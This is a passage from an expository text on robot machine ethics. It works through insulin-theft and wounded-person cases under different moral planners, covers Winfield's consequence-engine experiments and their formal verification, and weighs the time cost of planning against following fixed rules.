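| Wait an hour, then steal | 0.70 | 0.10 | −8 | 0.4 |

Utilitarianism favours stealing at once, while an absolute ban on theft favours waiting. A designer who is unsure which of them is right could average the two. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe this approach. Each theory gives every action a score, and each theory has a credence, which is the designer's confidence in it or the share of people who accept it. The robot picks the action with the highest total:

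total(action) = sum over theories of credence × the action's score under that theory

Suppose each theory has a credence of 0.5 and, under the ban, theft scores −t and waiting scores 0. Stealing at once then totals −2.5 − 0.5t and waiting totals −4.2, so Hal should steal if t is below 3.4. But the ban includes no number for how bad theft is on a scale where a death counts 10, so somebody has to invent t. A large t can make the credences almost irrelevant. If t is above about 337, Hal should wait even if the ban has a credence of only 1%. Philosophers call such an outcome fanatical because a theory with very low credence determines the choice.

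Kolker and colleagues let each moral consideration keep its own type of value, so they don't need a common scale. The designer supplies numbers for utility, and the planner averages them over the possible outcomes. The ban on theft takes a value of true or false, and any plan with a chance of theft breaks it. The designer can rank the moral theories or give them equal rank.

The planner first discards every plan outside the Pareto set. For example, it discards waiting an hour and then stealing, because that plan has a lower utility than stealing at once and breaks the same ban. Of the remaining plans, it picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability, which measures how likely the decision is to look wrong in hindsight. If several plans tie, it picks the one with the lowest cost.

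If Hal waits and dies, the decision looks wrong because stealing had the higher expected utility, so the non-acceptability of waiting is 0.84. If he steals, every outcome breaks a ban that waiting would not have broken, so the non-acceptability of stealing is 1. The planner therefore selects waiting, although waiting leads to 0.84 deaths on average and stealing to 0.5.

Even if Hal's situation were more desperate, stealing would not come out ahead of waiting. The non-acceptability of waiting can never exceed 1, even if he is certain to die, and that of stealing can never fall below 1, so stealing can at best tie when these two theories count equally. The method counts how often a decision looks wrong and ignores how badly wrong it looks, which is also why a rule against moving an injured person outweighed a one-in-five risk of death.

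In a longer version of the case, the planner reaches the opposite verdict. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten-minute step without insulin. He has a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house, which he must search once he arrives. When separate theories for Hal's well-being and Carla's are ranked equally, the planner chooses stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban on theft raises this to 0.237, but the planner still chooses stealing.

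The ban adds only 0.128. This appears to be the chance that Hal gets as far as taking the insulin, since it equals the chance that he survives two steps and is not caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The planner forbids the theft in the short version, where it is certain to happen, but lets Hal try in the long version, where he usually dies or is arrested first. A supposedly absolute ban thus counts for less when the theft is less likely to succeed.

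Kolker and colleagues suggest that the original 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But under their definition, Hal's death counts against a plan only if another plan was better for him in advance, and none was. Carla's chance of dying seems a better explanation, since it is about 0.11 if a death again counts as −10.

Changing whose life ranks first changes the result as expected. If Carla's life comes first, Hal has to stay at home. If Hal's own life comes first, any chance of saving it justifies the risk to her. When a theory that permits theft with compensation replaces the ban on theft, Hal leaves Carla the larger of two sums.

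Averaging can represent the difference between a 51% and a 99% credence, but it needs an exchange rate between theories. Kolker and colleagues' planner doesn't need one, but it can only rank a theory above, below or level with another. A designer could instead rescale every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. With two options and two theories that disagree, the robot then follows the theory with the higher credence, so no fanatical outcome is possible. But rescaling also removes differences in what is at stake, so a theory on which the choice hardly matters has as much influence as one on which somebody's life depends on it.

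The planner uses costs to break ties and to discard any plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget. Kolker and colleagues describe the budget as what an agent is willing to spend on morality before it reaches its goal. They set this limit because a purely ethical plan might never reach the goal. For example, software that managed a company's investments might give to charity until the company was bankrupt.

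With a budget, the robot's decision in the wounded-person case again reverses depending on the cost assignment. If the budget is 500 units, the robot can carry the person under cost assignment 1, which uses 60 units, but not under cost assignment 2, which uses 600. The budget takes priority over every moral theory in the system, so the designer should set it at least as carefully as the theories.

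### The consequence engine

Even a robot with good information and settled priorities has to work out what its actions will lead to, and it may have only seconds. The robot that Winfield used to keep others away from a virtual hole did this with a consequence engine, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs inside its control system. The engine works in four steps:

1. Set up the simulation with the current positions and movements of the robot and the people nearby.
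2. Simulate each action the robot could take next.
3. Score the predicted danger to the robot and to the human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose what is safest for the robot. Otherwise, choose what is least dangerous for the human.

Winfield gives the example of a human walking towards a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
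|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

The robot moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the human. A rule against collisions would have forbidden the only action that prevents the fall.

In the experiments, small wheeled robots played every role, including the human. The engine ran every half second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each round. Winfield simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, so the engine could test about 30 actions per round. Meanwhile, the ordinary controller kept the robot moving, updating ten times a second. The engine assumed that the human would continue in a straight line, and the next round, half a second later, corrected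 much of the error from that assumption.

These experiments tested the robot's choice of action more than its perception. A motion-tracking system supplied everyone's position, the programmers had specified the hole in advance, and the simulation ran on a separate laptop.

Simulating ten seconds ahead is enough to predict a fall into a hole in the floor, but not the outcome of a trip to hospital. At 600 times real time, simulating one hour takes six seconds. Since the wounded person's survival depends on chance, the robot would need perhaps 100 runs of each option to reliably tell a 0.95 chance from a 0.80 chance. Those 200 runs would take 20 minutes, and the ambulance might arrive before they finished. Telling 0.801 from 0.800 would take over a million runs of each option, so no robot could use simulation to apply a strict ranking to differences that small. Faster computers would shorten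 these times, but the robot would usually do better to use survival figures from past cases.

### Two people in danger

The robot always saved a single human but often failed when there were two, and its successes with two depended on luck. Both humans started the same distance from the hole, but because of small variations in position and timing, the engine sometimes detected danger to one slightly earlier. The robot then went to help that one and occasionally had time to go back for the other. When the engine detected both dangers at once, the robot wavered between the two humans and reached neither.

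Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute this "dithering" to the robot's lack of memory. The robot starts each round of simulation afresh, without considering the choice it made half a second earlier. But they call remembering the first decision and sticking to it "just as bad".

That seems too harsh for this experiment, in which a robot that stuck to its first choice would normally have saved someone. But if the first person stopped walking while the second continued, such a robot would be guarding somebody who was safe. A sensible compromise is to switch only when the gain is larger than the progress the robot would lose. The minimum margin of 0.2 in Vanderelst and Winfield's later robot works roughly this way.

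Winfield deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two humans because he thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. This is a good reason not to let an engineer decide that children come before adults, but it does little to justify having no rule at all. Even a coin toss would treat the two humans equally and keep the robot from hesitating.

### What formal verification proved

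Experiments cover only the runs that somebody carries out. For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield rewrote the engine as a small program so that a model checker could examine every possible run. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine followed its order of priorities, which put the human's safety ahead of the robot's.

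They also placed the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that in this world the robot always reached its destination, and that if it knew a human was in danger and had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that they had fallen.

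They could not prove that nobody falls. The first human never does, but the second falls with a probability of about 72%. The robot first moves to a far corner, the closest it can safely get to its destination. The engine does not rule out this move because nobody is in danger yet. By the time the second human is in danger, the hole lies between the robot and that human.

Even if a computer has proved a robot's ethical choices correct, the robot can still let someone fall most of the time. The engine evaluates one action at a time, and its designers acknowledge that it cannot foresee when an action will leave it with only unethical options. An ethical governor that checks only the next action has the same weakness. The proof also assumes that the simulator's predictions are right and that somebody has chosen the right priorities. These priorities do not change with context, so the program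 cannot, for example, let the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues address part of this in a later design, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They add a planner that proposes helpful actions when doing nothing would risk harm, so the ethical layer no longer depends on the ordinary controller for suggestions. They also add a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that logs how the robot reached each decision. They verified that the robot follows Asimov's laws, which again serve only as an illustration.

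Bremner and colleagues say that in an unpredictable world, nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given its information. Even this requires assumptions about the world. To prove that the robot ranks its options consistently, they assume that if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. This is true of fixed positions, but it may not hold if the robot's estimates change between comparisons.

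### Stored policies, fast rules and planning on the spot

A robot can save time by computing and storing a policy before it sets out, so that it only has to look up the action for its current state. It can instead follow simple rules, or plan on the spot and accept the delay. The table gives some reported times.

| Method | When it calculates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' weights for seven objectives | Beforehand | Nearly 5 hours |
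| Kolker and colleagues' planner | Beforehand | 0.044 to 0.059 seconds |
| Halder and colleagues' single score for 12 ranked rules | In traffic | 0.38 seconds on average |
| Halder and colleagues' step-by-step procedure | In traffic | 4.9 seconds on average |

The problems differ too much in size to tell from these times which method is generally faster. In practice, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 5 metres during a 0.38-second delay and 68 metres during a 4.9-second delay.

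In the insulin case, Kolker and colleagues' planner looks fast enough to run again whenever the situation changes, but that case has only 286 combinations of state and time. Even without counting costs, the search had to examine 243 of them, so it skipped only 43. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory the planner needs to grow exponentially, because a plan can unfold in so many ways. They recommend the current version only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

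A stored policy avoids the delay but covers only the states its designers modelled, and they have to leave out most facts to keep the number of states manageable. If the wounded person turns out to be trapped under a shelf and the model doesn't include that fact, the policy will treat them like any other wounded person.

Following rules is usually quicker than calculating consequences, which takes a lot of computation because there are many combinations of actions, the results are uncertain and other agents also act. Szabo and Modgil point out that in one simple logic for rules with exceptions, the time needed to draw a conclusion grows only in proportion to the number of rules, although researchers disagree about whether rule-based ethics is efficient in general.

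They illustrate this with a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains scarce insulin that dozens of people may need if the blockade continues. The robot can save only one room and will lose both if it thinks for too long. Its rule is to go where someone is in immediate danger. Its hurried calculation predicts a long blockade and favours the insulin, but a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon.

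Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence of utilitarianism when its estimates are unreliable, separately for each action. In their example, they multiply the credence by 0.1 for saving the insulin and leave it unchanged for saving the patient. They show that this can make the robot choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose one theory scores options A and B at 10 and 6, and another scores them at 3 and 2. With equal credences, B's weighted total is 4. If the first theory's credence for A falls to 0.09 and the second's rises to 0.91, A's total is about 3.6, so the robot chooses B although both theories favour A. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

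The result looks more like a sign that the method puts the doubt in the wrong place. Whether the blockade will last is a question about outcomes, so the robot should represent it as a probability. If 30 people would die without the insulin in a lasting blockade, saving the insulin saves more lives in expectation than going to the patient, as long as the chance that the blockade lasts is above 1 in 30. A hurried estimate of that chance could be badly wrong and still fall on the correct side of 1 in 30. Someone who thinks the robot should go to the patient anyway is relying on the rule about immediate danger, and could give that rule more weight directly.

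Szabo and Modgil say that rules deserve less credence in situations their writers did not foresee, such as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. Emergencies are often unusual as well as urgent, so the robot's rules are most likely to be wrong when it has the least time to calculate.

Building moral reasoning into agents that have to act in real time with incomplete knowledge is still an open challenge, according to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues. A partial solution is to run a rule and a planner together. The robot immediately starts doing what the rule recommends and switches only if the planner finds a clearly better action in time.

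The more harm a delay does, the less time the planner may take. If the wounded person loses one percentage point of survival per minute and a life is worth 3,000 units, ten seconds of planning loses 5 units, far less than the 151 units a perfect check is worth. The car can't spare that much time. In both cases, the rule should start with an action that leaves the other options open, such as braking or calling for help.
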